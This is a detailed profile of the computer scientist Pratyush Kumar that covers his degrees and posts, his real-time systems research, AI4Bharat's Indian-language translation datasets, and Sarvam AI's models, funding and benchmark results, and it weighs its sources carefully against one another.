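# Pratyush Kumar: his career from IIT Bombay and ETH Zurich to Sarvam AI

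## Education, research posts and teaching, and how well each date is documented

Pratyush Kumar is an Indian computer scientist and the chief executive of Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that builds AI models for Indian languages. He founded it with the engineer Vivek Raghavan in 2023. He leads its product development, research and strategy, according to Business Today's *Meet the minds behind Sarvam AI* (2026). He was still speaking publicly as its co-founder in September 2026 (Business Standard, *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade*, 2026). Before Sarvam, he did research at IBM and Microsoft, taught at IIT Madras, one of India's leading public engineering universities, in Chennai, and co-founded AI4Bharat, a lab there for Indian-language AI.

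### Some terms

Much of Kumar's later work concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. This lets them write, translate and answer questions. Each token costs money to process, and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) tends to split Hindi words into many small pieces if it was trained on little Hindi. Peak XV, one of Sarvam's investors, argued in a 2023 post, *Sarvam's Mission to Build a UPI for AI*, that a tokenizer trained on Indian languages would make AI far cheaper to serve. Peak XV also put the share of Indian-language text in the leading global models' training data at under 1%.

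A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers inside it that training sets. According to Rahul M's *Who Is Pratyush Kumar?* (2026), Sarvam-M has 24 billion parameters, and the much smaller Sarvam 2B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 40% of them in Indian languages. He calls both models open source. For language models, that usually means at least open weights, where the developer publishes the parameters and anyone can download and run the model.

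The scheduled languages are the 22 in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. They include Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, but not English. Journalists often call them the 22 official languages.

Sovereign AI means AI that a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. People disagree about how much of it has to be domestic. A model that engineers train in India on American chips meets some definitions but not others. Sarvam AI says its platform has "everything developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India", which is a demanding standard if taken literally. The term reflects a worry about dependence. Raghavan warned in November 2026 that foreign models could make the country a digital colony, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

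### Degrees and posts

The most precise dates for Kumar's early career come from his own short biography on an IIT Madras website, *Pratyush Kumar*. He writes that he received bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering from IIT Bombay in August 2009 and completed a doctorate in computer engineering at ETH Zurich, under Lothar Thiele, in January 2014. He then spent over two and a half years at IBM Research in Bangalore and "a few months" consulting for machine learning startups, and joined IIT Madras as an assistant professor in April 2018.

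Almost the same text appears in *The Challenge*, on the website of his teaching venture, PadhAI, and a shorter version appears in *Research*, on his IIT Madras departmental homepage. The three versions agree, but their agreement adds little evidence because all of them presumably come from Kumar himself.

Kumar's move to IIT Madras is better documented. The computer science department announced his arrival on 28 March 2018 in a notice, IIT Madras' *Dr. Pratyush Kumar joined the department faculty* (2018). The notice is dated a few days before the April start he gives, a minor difference. The department also confirmed the year of his doctorate and his job at IBM, and it named a second employer, Multicoreware Inc., which Kumar leaves out of his biography.

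According to NDTV's *India's Sarvam AI Is All The Rage*, which draws on Kumar's LinkedIn page, he started at IBM in 2015, served on the IIT Madras faculty from 2018 to 2021 and stayed on as adjunct faculty. The article also lists two years as a researcher at Microsoft, without giving the dates.

A second profile, NDTV's *Meet Pratyush Kumar, Co-Brain Of Sarvam AI* (2026), puts Microsoft directly after IBM. This can't be right if the other dates are. Even if Kumar started at IBM on the first day of 2015, his two and a half years there would have ended in the middle of 2017, and he was at IIT Madras by April 2018. That leaves at most nine months, some of which he spent consulting, so two years at Microsoft do not fit. The department also did not mention Microsoft when it listed his previous employers in 2018.

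Kumar probably worked at Microsoft Research from roughly 2021 to 2023, between his full-time faculty post and Sarvam. In December 2023, Peak XV listed his employers as Microsoft Research, IIT Madras and IBM Research, apparently in reverse chronological order. The dates are therefore a fairly safe inference, but the exact months are unknown. He may also have started at Microsoft before he gave up the faculty post.

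Kumar writes that he went to IBM "then", after the doctorate, but there is an earlier gap of at least eleven months between the doctorate in January 2014 and a start at IBM in 2015. He must have started by about the summer of 2015 to fit in two and a half years at IBM and some consulting before April 2018. That leaves a year to a year and a half with no post listed. The department gave no dates for his time at Multicoreware, which could fall in this gap or be part of the consulting just before IIT Madras.

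Kumar's own biographies all list a master's degree from IIT Bombay as well as a BTech, but Business Today, Rahul M and both NDTV profiles mention only the BTech. The journalists probably just shortened the entry. Kumar gives one date for both degrees, which would fit the five-year dual-degree programmes that the IITs run, but he is the only source for the master's degree.

Kumar was a regular assistant professor at IIT Madras for about three years, but Rahul M mentions only an adjunct faculty post there, which usually means teaching or advising part-time alongside a main job elsewhere. The adjunct post is, if anything, less well documented than the professorship. The institute's publications site still lists him as an assistant professor, evidently because nobody has updated it. His page on the website of IIT Madras' data science school lists eleven papers but no job title.

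| Degree or post | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BTech and MTech, IIT Bombay | August 2009 | IIT Madras (his own biography) |
| Doctorate, ETH Zurich | January 2014 | IIT Madras (biography); IIT Madras (notice) for the year |
| IBM Research, Bangalore | From 2015, for over two and a half years | NDTV for the start; IIT Madras for the length |
| Consulting for startups | A few months before April 2018 | IIT Madras (biography) |
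| Multicoreware Inc. | Unknown, before March 2018 | IIT Madras (notice) |
| Assistant professor, IIT Madras | April 2018 to 2021 | IIT Madras for the start; NDTV for the end |
| One Fourth Labs, co-founder | 2019 to 2021 | NDTV |
| Microsoft Research | Two years, probably about 2021 to 2023 | NDTV for the length; the years are an inference |
| Adjunct faculty, IIT Madras | Current in February 2026 | NDTV |
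| Sarvam AI, co-founder | From August 2023 | Sarvam AI; Rahul M has July |

### One Fourth Labs and PadhAI

In January 2019, nine months into the IIT Madras job, Kumar launched One Fourth Labs with Mitesh Khapra, a colleague in the same department who had also studied at IIT Bombay and worked at IBM Research. The institute's incubation cell supported the company, whose main product was an online school called PadhAI. The name can mean "studies" or "study AI" in Hindi, and it sounds like the Tamil word for "path".

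Explaining the reasoning at the launch, Kumar told reporters that there were already plenty of AI courses, but most were expensive and not designed with Indian students in mind (DT Next, *IIT-M launches online start-up course in AI*, 2019). Khapra made an economic argument in NDTV's *IIT Madras Startup To Train Students On Artificial Intelligence At Nominal Costs*, saying that the Indian IT industry had survived earlier waves of technology by retraining its workers, but that this wave required mathematics as well as practice.

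The first course taught deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. It began on 1 February 2019 and ran for four months, with 80 hours of lectures and about as much time again for assignments. Students and faculty members paid Rs 1,000, about 14 US dollars at the time, and working professionals paid Rs 5,000. (The founders' site adds 18% tax, which makes it Rs 1,180 and Rs 5,900.)

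According to the course page, PadhAI's *Your instructors*, students started with basic Python and the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, a 1943 model that adds up yes-or-no inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. They then moved on to the perceptron, gradient descent, backpropagation (the standard method for working out how to change each parameter to reduce the error), and networks for images and sequences. Khapra and Kumar taught the early models with a single scheme they called the six jars: data, task, model, loss function, learning algorithm and evaluation. Lectures on theory alternated with sessions in which students coded the same model.

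The last part of the course covered attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the words of the source sentence as a translation model generates each word of the translation. Today's large language models also depend on attention. For the final project, students built an app like Google Lens to read text in photographs for a few Indian languages. The founders also promised the best students a place in a summer "garage", an AI residency at the IIT Madras Research Park.

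A second course, on the foundations of data science, followed in January 2020 at the same student price, as Babu reported in *IITM-incubated One-Fourth Labs launches affordable data science course* (2020). Its page, PadhAI's *Why Learn Data Science?*, lists 22 weeks of material, from reading data files in Python to probability, confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. The founders also advertised a machine learning course, which would complete a series of three over 15 months.

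They also acknowledged that these were not IIT Madras courses and that students got only a certificate from the startup, with no credit from the institute. They said PadhAI offered no help with finding jobs and supplied no computing power, so students ran their exercises on Google's free Colaboratory service.

The number of people who took the courses is less certain. Rahul M writes that PadhAI taught deep learning to 50,000 students between 2016 and 2023, for as little as Rs 1,000 a course. The starting year is almost certainly wrong, because Kumar was at IBM in 2016 and joined IIT Madras two years later. According to the launch reports, the first course started in February 2019.

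The end date is less of a problem. NDTV reports that Kumar's role at One Fourth Labs ended in 2021, but the school could have continued without him, so 2023 may well be right for PadhAI.

The founders' own figure is lower than 50,000. PadhAI advertised a learning network of "over 10,000 AI enthusiasts from India" on an undated page, written while the machine learning course was still forthcoming, which suggests about 2020. Enrolment could have grown fivefold afterwards, especially during the pandemic. But a "network" of enthusiasts is hard to count precisely, and neither number separates people who paid from those who signed up, or those who finished from those who dropped out. Electronics For You's *Two Startups From IIT-Madras Join Hands To Create AI Course* gives a third figure, one lakh (100,000), but this was a target for a partnership with another startup, GUVI, to teach AI in regional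 languages. The safest reading is that PadhAI reached over 10,000 people by about 2020, according to its founders, and that 50,000 is possible but unconfirmed.

### What institutional records can and cannot show

University records are good for Kumar's posts and sometimes for dates, but much worse for what he did in those posts, and even simple counts can mislead. IIT Madras lists 82 publications under his name. Of the 20 most recent, six are about fluid flow, refrigeration or the mechanics of materials, and four of those six have the same co-author, Shaligram Tiwari. The six are almost certainly the work of other people called Kumar, which would mean that the total of 82 overstates his output.

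Vidwan's *Dr Pratyush Kumar*, his entry in a national database of researchers, lists ten months of academic experience and none in industry. Ten months from April 2018 is early 2019, so somebody probably filled in the form then and never updated it. The zero for industry was wrong even then, because he had already spent years at IBM. A blank in such a database is therefore weak evidence that something didn't happen.

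The sources give few details of his research. The department's notice listed his fields as machine learning and cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that sense and control physical equipment. On his IIT Madras homepage, Kumar mentions a chip to speed up deep learning, part of an Indian effort to design a home-grown microprocessor, and open datasets for Indian languages and sign language. He uses "we" when describing both, so his own share in the work is unclear. Peak XV credits him with research ranging from GPU design to language models, but it had invested in his company and does not specify which work he did for which employer. For his time at IBM, the biographies give only the city and the length of his stay.

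## His published research, from timing guarantees to Indian-language translation

In Zurich, Kumar looked for ways to prove that computers controlling machines would finish their work on time. He then worked on solar panels and chatbots at IBM. Since about 2020 he has mostly published datasets and models for Indian languages.

### Which papers are his

Like the publication list at IIT Madras, the author database CSAuthors mixes in other people's papers. It lists at least 114 papers under his name from 2004 to 2024, but ten are almost certainly not his. Five of these are about cyclic codes, a topic in algebra, and three are about controlling chemical plants. The other two, on search tools for online shopping, date from 2004 and 2008, before he had finished his first degree. The database also counts some papers twice, as a preprint and as the published version.

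The other lists disagree with this one and with each other. Vidwan lists 99 papers and a book, while IIT Madras lists 82 papers. Two of the papers on the IIT Madras list, from 2012 and 2013, are about databases and look nothing like his Zurich work at the time. The safest way to identify his papers is by affiliation and co-authors, mainly Lothar Thiele for the Zurich work and Mitesh Khapra and Anoop Kunchukuttan for the Indian-language work.

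### Proving that a computer will be on time

Kumar's 2014 doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich was "Hard real-time guarantees in cyber-physical systems". The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists two advisers, Thiele and the scheduling theorist Sanjoy Baruah. A hard real-time guarantee is a proof that a computer system will meet every deadline, even in the worst case. Engineers want one for systems like a car's brakes, where a correct answer is useless if it comes late. Testing can't provide this proof because the worst combination of events may never occur in a test.

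An example with invented numbers shows how such a proof works and how heat can invalidate it. One processor runs two recurring tasks. The first needs 2 ms of work in every 5 ms and the second needs 4 ms in every 10 ms, so each uses 40% of the processor, for a total load of 80%. Each job is due when the next job of the same task arrives. The processor always works on the job with the nearest deadline, a rule called earliest deadline first. It is a classic theorem that, with deadlines set this way, this rule meets every deadline as long as the total load is no more than 100%, so the system is safe at 80%.

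Now the chip overheats and drops to 75% of its normal speed. The jobs take 2.67 ms and 5.33 ms, which gives the processor 10.67 ms of work in each 10 ms, a load of about 107%. Some job must eventually be late, so the guarantee fails even though the software hasn't changed.

A short slowdown would do no harm, though. The tasks need 8 ms of full-speed work every 10 ms. If the chip is slow for 8 ms and fast for the other 2 ms, it does exactly that much work. So the length of the slowdown matters, and it depends on how hot the chip was at the start and how hard it has been working.

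Kumar and Thiele (2012), in *Timing Analysis on a Processor with Temperature-Controlled Speed Scaling*, studied the timing of jobs on a processor whose speed depends on its temperature. In earlier work, software usually planned the jobs and the processor's speed to keep the chip within its temperature limit. A feedback loop instead uses temperature sensors to adjust the speed directly. This protects the chip whatever the software does, but it makes the timing hard to analyse because the temperature sets the speed, the speed determines how quickly the work gets done, and the work heats the chip.

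They showed that "an intuitive notion of monotonicity" still holds for such a processor. Roughly, this means that extra work never makes a job finish sooner. This needs proof because scheduling has well-known anomalies in which shortening one job delays the rest. Where monotonicity holds, an engineer can analyse the heaviest possible stream of jobs and skip the lighter ones. Kumar and Thiele used this property to calculate the longest possible delay for a job as a function of the starting temperature. They published a 26-page journal article on the same subject, *Worst-case guarantees on a processor with temperature-based feedback control of speed*, in 2014.

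At least nine of the titles CSAuthors lists for Kumar from 2010 to 2014 concern heat, and one of the earliest describes a neural network that simulates a chip's temperature.

Later in 2012, Kumar and Thiele proposed two guarantees for systems that face rare events in *Quantifying the Effect of Rare Timing Events with Settling-Time and Overshoot*. The system meets every deadline in normal operation, and after a rare event there is a proven limit on how long it can keep missing them. Under an ordinary guarantee, a system fails if a rare event can cause even one missed deadline, so an engineer may have to pay for a faster processor that the system almost never needs.

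In the invented example, suppose the chip runs at 75% speed for 30 ms. It falls behind by 0.5 ms of full-speed work every 10 ms, so 1.5 ms of work is overdue when full speed returns. The chip then has 2 ms to spare in the next 10 ms, enough to clear the backlog, and every job that arrives after it recovers finishes on time. That would be acceptable for many machines.

In 2014, Dhruva, Kumar and colleagues went into still more detail in *Computing a Language-Based Guarantee for Timing Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, working out which patterns of met and missed deadlines can occur. Their method starts by assuming that no pattern is possible. A model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a system described mathematically, then finds a pattern that can occur. The method adds this pattern to the rules and repeats the process until the checker finds no more. For one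 task in a three-processor example, the resulting rules allow two missed deadlines in a row but never a third.

They then applied the method to a simulated cart balancing an upright pendulum. A controller reads the cart's position every 0.6 seconds, but its response can take up to 0.72 seconds, so the design fails the ordinary test. A faster processor wouldn't help, and the shared connection between the parts would have to be at least 37.5% faster. But the pendulum can tolerate some late responses if they are not too close together. Dhruva and colleagues proved that every possible pattern of late responses met their stability requirement, which was that any disturbance at least halves every six readings, so the design works without new hardware.

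Their method is slow, taking as long as 18 hours on a server to analyse systems with up to five processor cores. It is also unclear how much of the work was Kumar's. Neil Dhruva, the first author, had written his bachelor's thesis at ETH on the subject, and the paper cites it for details, so Kumar may have been mainly a supervisor. The two 2012 papers are better evidence of his own work because he was the first of two authors on both.

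He continued to work on timing after his doctorate. *Can real-time systems be chaotic?* (Thiele and Kumar, 2015) appeared at a conference on embedded software.

### Solar panels, farmers and smaller models

Between 2015 and 2018, Kumar's papers moved to solar power and then to chatbots. The solar papers deal with problems such as detecting when panels underperform and controlling how much power they produce. One from 2016 combines measurements with the physics of solar panels.

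FarmChat (2018) is closer to his later work. Kumar, Mohit Jain and colleagues built a chatbot that answered farmers' questions in Hindi and tried it with 34 farmers near Ranchi in eastern India. They compared a version that only spoke with one that also showed text. Farmers' preferences depended partly on how well they could read and use a phone. The researchers concluded that a chatbot could meet farmers' need for information on a large scale. That is an optimistic conclusion from a small study, which tested whether people could use the system and would accept its answers but didn't measure any effect on their crops.

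Two preprints from 2023 come from his time at Microsoft. DSFormer, by Rahul Chand, Yashoteja Prabhu and Kumar, shrinks language models. These models store most of their parameters in large tables of numbers. DSFormer replaces each table with the product of two others, one small and one mostly zeros, which together take less space to store. It achieved up to 40% better compression than competing methods.

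The other preprint, PwR ("programming with representations"), is about people who write software by chatting with an AI model. After several rounds of instructions, a user may no longer know how the model has interpreted them. PwR displays the model's current interpretation in ordinary language. In a laboratory study with 14 people, the display made the system easier to follow. Expert programmers used it to check the model's work, and less experienced ones for reassurance.

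### AI4Bharat and the shortage of data

Kumar founded AI4Bharat with Khapra and Kunchukuttan, a translation researcher at Microsoft. (Bharat is the Hindi name for India.) The lab existed by 2020, when its name appeared in the title of a paper on Indian-language text collections. In July 2022, the Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and his wife Rohini, a philanthropist, gave the lab Rs 36 crore (360 million rupees, or about 4.5 million US dollars at the time). The donation funded the new Nilekani Centre at AI4Bharat, at IIT Madras.

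The lab's main problem was a shortage of data. A translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. About 97% of Indians speak one of the 22 scheduled languages as their first language, but *IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023) notes that several of these languages had no published translation data.

This is partly because English is the default language for much of Indian business, higher education, government and law, so many Indian languages have little presence online. The translations that do exist are hard to find automatically because websites rarely label one page as the translation of another. Earlier researchers had relied on the few sources that were easy to match, such as the prime minister's speeches and government press releases. One older project paid for translations in 12 languages but produced only 50,000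 sentences for each, all about health or tourism.

In 16 years, the shared tasks at the field's main translation workshop had covered only four Indian languages. Gala and colleagues blame this on a lack of academic interest, which they attribute to the shortage of data.

### Samanantar: finding translations nobody had labelled

AI4Bharat's first major parallel corpus was Samanantar, which covers English and 11 Indian languages and appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. The name means "parallel" in Hindi. Samanantar relies on the web containing many sentences in different languages with the same meaning, even if nobody translated one from the other. For example, two newspapers might report the same cricket score in Tamil and English.

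The researchers started with IndicCorp, the lab's own collection of web text in Indian languages. They ran the sentences through LaBSE, a Google neural network that turns a sentence in any of more than 100 languages into a long list of numbers. Google had trained it to produce similar lists for sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. For each Indian-language sentence, the researchers searched a large collection of English sentences for the one with the most similar list, and kept the pair only if the match was close enough.

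The mining roughly tripled the available data. Together with older collections, Samanantar had 49.7 million sentence pairs.

This method can pair sentences that are similar but don't mean the same thing. A sentence about 40 new schools and one about 50 new schools may get nearly the same numbers, and a system that trains on such pairs learns small errors. A stricter cut-off removes more of the bad pairs but also some good ones. Gala and colleagues later filtered Samanantar again for their own corpus, which includes only 19.4 million of its pairs. They kept an even smaller share of a larger collection that Meta had mined for its translation project, NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), about 85 million of 448 million pairs.

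Mining also doesn't work for languages with very little text on the web. Samanantar left out half of India's scheduled languages, including Santali, Dogri and Bodo.

### IndicTrans2: all 22 languages

Gala and colleagues describe the lab's IndicTrans2 as the first translation model to support all 22 of India's scheduled languages. Its training data, the Bharat Parallel Corpus Collection, contains about 230 million sentence pairs, of which about 126 million were new.

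| Source of the sentence pairs | Millions of pairs |
|---|---|
| Samanantar, after filtering | 19.4 |
| Meta's NLLB, after filtering | 85.0 |
| Older human translations | 1.5 |
| New, mined from separate texts | 121.7 |
| New, mined from matching documents | 4.4 |
| New human translations | 0.8 |

People translated only about 1% of these pairs, but for the smallest languages that 1% was almost everything. Hindi has about 39 million pairs in the collection. Santali has about 24,000, all of them translated by people for this project. For seven languages, no human-made parallel data had existed before. (Gala and colleagues give the number of new human translations as 644,000. Their own table has another 140,000, from a set called "Daily", which the headline figure seems to leave out.)

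They also used about 800 million artificial pairs, which the table above does not include. To make these, a translation model translates ordinary text into another language, and the new model then trains to translate the result back. This technique, called back-translation, gives the new model plenty of practice in writing natural sentences, since only the text it translates from is artificial.

To test the model, the lab built a benchmark called IN22, with the same sentences in all 22 languages. One part has 1,024 sentences from Indian articles on 13 subjects, such as law, health and sport. The other has 1,503 sentences of everyday conversation. Most earlier tests had contained little about India. But all the sentences in IN22 were originally in English, so it tests translation from English better than translation into English. Someone writing directly in Tamil uses idioms and word orders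 that a translator working from English might not.

Gala and colleagues say in their summary that IndicTrans2 surpassed existing models on several benchmarks, but they later say that it performed "at par" with NLLB and with Google's and Microsoft's commercial systems. The later, more modest claim is safer. Their main measure, chrF++, counts how many short strings of letters and words a translation shares with a human one, so a good translation that uses different words can score low. They also used human judges and a second automatic measure. Their best-known chart, which shows progress by language, is less exact than it looks because they adjusted some values slightly to make it easier to read.

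The strongest argument for IndicTrans2 may be its licence. Meta had released NLLB for non-commercial use only, so an Indian company could not build a product on it. AI4Bharat released its models and data under terms that allow commercial use. It also offered a version with 211 million parameters, about a fifth of the size, which is cheaper to run. Another version translates between any two of the 22 languages without going through English.

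IndicTrans2 was a leading system in 2023 but no longer is. It translates one sentence at a time, whereas the general-purpose LLMs of 2025 and 2026 can translate a whole document, keep its terms consistent and follow instructions about tone. The data and the benchmark have probably stayed more useful than the model, since newer systems still need examples in Santali or Dogri to learn from.

### How much of this was Kumar's work

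Kumar is second to last of Samanantar's 18 authors, just before Khapra, and eleventh of IndicTrans2's 14. IndicTrans2 credits its first two authors with equal contributions and lists Khapra as the contact. According to a footnote, Kumar did his part while at AI4Bharat and Microsoft, which fits the dates journalists' accounts suggest for his time there.

Kumar was the first author of at least eleven papers between 2011 and 2014, according to IIT Madras. On the 14 language papers that the research database NLPExplorer lists for 2020 to 2024, he is never first, and he is last on five. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, and the last places usually go to the people who lead the group. By then, Kumar was probably choosing projects, finding money for them and supervising students, but this is an inference from convention, and a list of 18 names doesn't show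 what each person did.

Vivek Raghavan also co-wrote both papers. He was then at AI4Bharat and the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that the Nilekanis co-founded. He and Kumar had therefore worked together on Indian-language data for at least two years when they started Sarvam AI in 2023.

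## Sarvam AI: its models, its funding and the dispute over Chinese models

Kumar and Raghavan founded Sarvam in August 2023. Kumar was a researcher. According to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*, Raghavan had been chief product manager and biometric architect for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints and irises. He had also mentored AI4Bharat.

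Raghavan's duties at Sarvam are less clearly documented than Kumar's. When Business Today interviewed them in early 2026, Raghavan explained who would buy Sarvam's products and why India needed its own models, while Kumar talked about training the models. The split isn't strict, and they answered their critics together in November 2026.

### Funding

Sarvam announced its first $41 million in funding in December 2023. The venture capital firm Lightspeed led the investment, joined by Peak XV and Khosla Ventures. In June 2026 the company raised another $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. HCLTech, one of India's largest IT services companies, invested $150 million of that.

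Some reports give different amounts. Business Today put the total before the June round at $54 million, while Sarvam AI's site lists only $41 million, so there may have been a smaller investment in between. Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026) puts the June round at $300 million. Perhaps $300 million was the target and $234 million the amount investors had committed so far, but that is a guess.

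The government may also become a shareholder. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a plan to give the government 1–2% of the company in return for subsidised computing. At the June valuation, that stake would be worth $15–30 million.

### From Sarvam-1 to Sarvam-M

Sarvam-1, released in October 2024, was a small language model, in the same class as the smaller versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Sarvam published it under its own licence, then switched to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use, for later models.

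Sarvam-M followed in May 2025. Sarvam built it on Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instead of training a model from scratch. Companies often do this to save money, because the original developer has already paid for the most expensive stage. But it was an awkward choice of flagship for a company that had promised sovereign AI.

In April 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam-M 8 points on its general index of model ability, less than half the score of Sarvam's newest model. Sarvam has since withdrawn Sarvam-M from its paid service.

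### Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B

Sarvam unveiled its next two models at a government-hosted AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and published their weights in March. This time it trained them from scratch. The larger one, Sarvam-105B, has about 106 billion parameters but uses only 10.3 billion of them for any one token, according to the company's model card, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*. (Some launch reports said about 9 billion, but the model card is the better source.)

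This design is a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model passes every token through the same large block of parameters in each layer. Sarvam-105B instead has 128 smaller blocks, or experts. For each token, a small network called a router scores every expert and picks the eight highest. The model then adds up the outputs of those eight, giving more weight to the ones that scored higher. One extra expert handles every token.

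Eight of the 128 experts is about 6%, but the model uses nearly 10% of its parameters because the extra expert and the attention mechanism always run. The name "expert" is a bit misleading, because the router learns during training where to send each token, and nobody assigns one expert to law and another to Tamil.

The design saves computation but not memory, because any expert might be needed next and all 106 billion parameters have to be loaded. Even compressed to one byte each, they don't fit in the 80 gigabytes of a single Nvidia H100 chip, so Sarvam instructs users to split the model across two.

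A router can also favour a few experts early in training. Those experts then receive more training, improve and are sent still more tokens, while the rest learn almost nothing. Sarvam AI's technical post, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, describes two precautions. The company scored each expert independently, so that a higher score for one did not lower the others, and added a correction that spreads tokens more evenly.

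Sarvam trained its 105B model on 12 trillion tokens and its smaller model, which uses 2.4 billion parameters per token and is much cheaper to train, on 16 trillion. Both then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and is trained to favour the attempts that earned the most reward. A model learns nothing this way from a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt earns the same reward. Sarvam therefore filtered out such problems and had its models make more attempts at the ones they solved only some of the time.

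It is less clear how many languages the models handle well. In the model card, Sarvam AI claims leading performance for the model's size in 22 Indian languages. The user documentation, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, lists only English and the ten most spoken Indian languages, and according to the technical post, a substantial part of the training was devoted to those ten. The models probably perform worse in languages such as Santali and Dogri, for which AI4Bharat had to commission translations by hand.

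### How good are they?

Sarvam's own results look strong. The table compares the 105B model with three open-weight models of similar size: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba.

| Test (% correct or completed) | Sarvam-105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
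| AIME 25 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 (customer service with software tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Sarvam's model beat GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of the 14 tests that Sarvam published for this group. The independent results in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, are much less favorable. On the Artificial Analysis index, Sarvam-105B scored 18, behind GLM-4.5-Air at 23 and gpt-oss-120b at 33. Sarvam-30B scored 12, while the best model of its size scored 30.

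Part of the explanation is that Artificial Analysis uses different tests. Sarvam-105B scored 1.5% on a set of hard tasks that a model must complete by typing computer commands, while GLM-4.5-Air scored 20.5%. Sarvam's model also did badly on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, because it tends to give a wrong answer when it should decline to answer. But it scored slightly higher than GLM-4.5-Air on some tasks that require using tools over several steps.

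I would trust the independent index more, since a company can choose which tests to publish. Sarvam's post also has at least one mistake. The text lists the 30B model's score on AIME 25 as 88.3, but the table lists it as 80.0. The 105B model's score is 88.3, so somebody probably copied it across.

By September 2026, the leading models were far ahead of Sarvam's. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53, and GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, at 42. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index by then, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Sarvam's 18, but Sarvam-105B had already trailed older open models in April. Sarvam has since replaced the model's weights with a version called 1711, presumably for 17 November. The new version may be better, but the documentation still lists the scores from March.

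Sarvam also tried the 105B model on a January 2026 paper from JEE Main, the entrance examination for many Indian engineering colleges. The model answered 70 of the 75 questions correctly on the first attempt, and each of the 75 correctly in at least one of two attempts. The examination took place after the model's training data ended. But the model can't process images, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro first described the diagrams in words.

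The company's main claim is about Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts into all 22 scheduled languages, in both native scripts and the Latin alphabet, and had Gemini 3 choose the better of two models' answers. Sarvam-105B won 90% of these comparisons on average. This is probably a real strength, but Sarvam designed the test. The prompts were also originally in English, a weakness the test shares with AI4Bharat's translation benchmark, and an AI judge may miss unnatural phrasing that a native speaker would notice.

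### The headlines about Gemini and ChatGPT

In February 2026, many Indian readers saw headlines that Sarvam had beaten Gemini and ChatGPT. A typical one, *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, appeared on a website of ICAI, India's accountancy institute. These stories were mainly about Sarvam Vision, a separate model with 3 billion parameters that reads text from images of documents.

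According to The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta*, Sarvam reported leading results on three tests of reading scanned documents. Two of them, olmOCR-Bench and OmniDocBench, are public, and the company ran OmniDocBench on English documents. The third was Sarvam's own test for Indian languages. A small specialised model can plausibly beat a general one at reading scanned pages, and such a model is useful for a country with large numbers of paper records in a dozen scripts. But reading a page is a much narrower skill than answering questions about it, so the results don't mean that Sarvam had a better chatbot.

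### Government chips and a small budget

In April 2025, the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of Rs 10,370 crore (103.7 billion rupees), selected Sarvam as the first startup to receive its support. Sarvam trained its models on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, which it got through the Indian data centre company Yotta.

Kumar has said that the computing for three models cost about $20 million or slightly less. This seems plausible from a rough calculation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the main training of the 30B and 105B models needed about 10^24 operations. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 30% of that in practice. The two runs would then take all 4,096 chips about nine days and, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, cost about $2 million. That leaves most of the $20 million for experiments, failed runs, reinforcement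 learning and the third model. Salaries would be extra, and the real cost of the computing would be higher if Kumar was quoting the subsidised price.

The team was also small. Kumar told Business Today that 30–40 people worked on the models and about 15 formed the core group for language models. He said that Sarvam was "setting technical rather than financial goals", and recalled the investor Vinod Khosla telling him that he spent most of his time on technology, not finance. Kumar preferred to measure progress by how much of the knowledge needed to build a competitive model Sarvam could develop in-house.

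He also defended frugality, which to him means using few resources without cutting corners on the fundamentals. He said people mistake it for *jugaad*, a Hindi word for an improvised fix. Jaspreet Bindra, the founder of the consultancy AI & Beyond, admired the results but told Business Today that "sometimes we take too much pride in frugality". He thought the same teams could do far more with enough money and chips.

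The benchmark results mostly support Bindra. Sarvam showed that a small team can train a respectable model for a few tens of millions of dollars. But its models were behind their open rivals when they came out, and the company notes that other labs train their newest models with much larger clusters and budgets. Raghavan also accepts that Sarvam will need sustained funding.

### Token Factory

In November 2026 Sarvam hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, a former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer (Business Today, *Sarvam's next big bet*, 2026). A week later it launched Token Factory, which lets other companies run AI models on chips in India and pay by the token.

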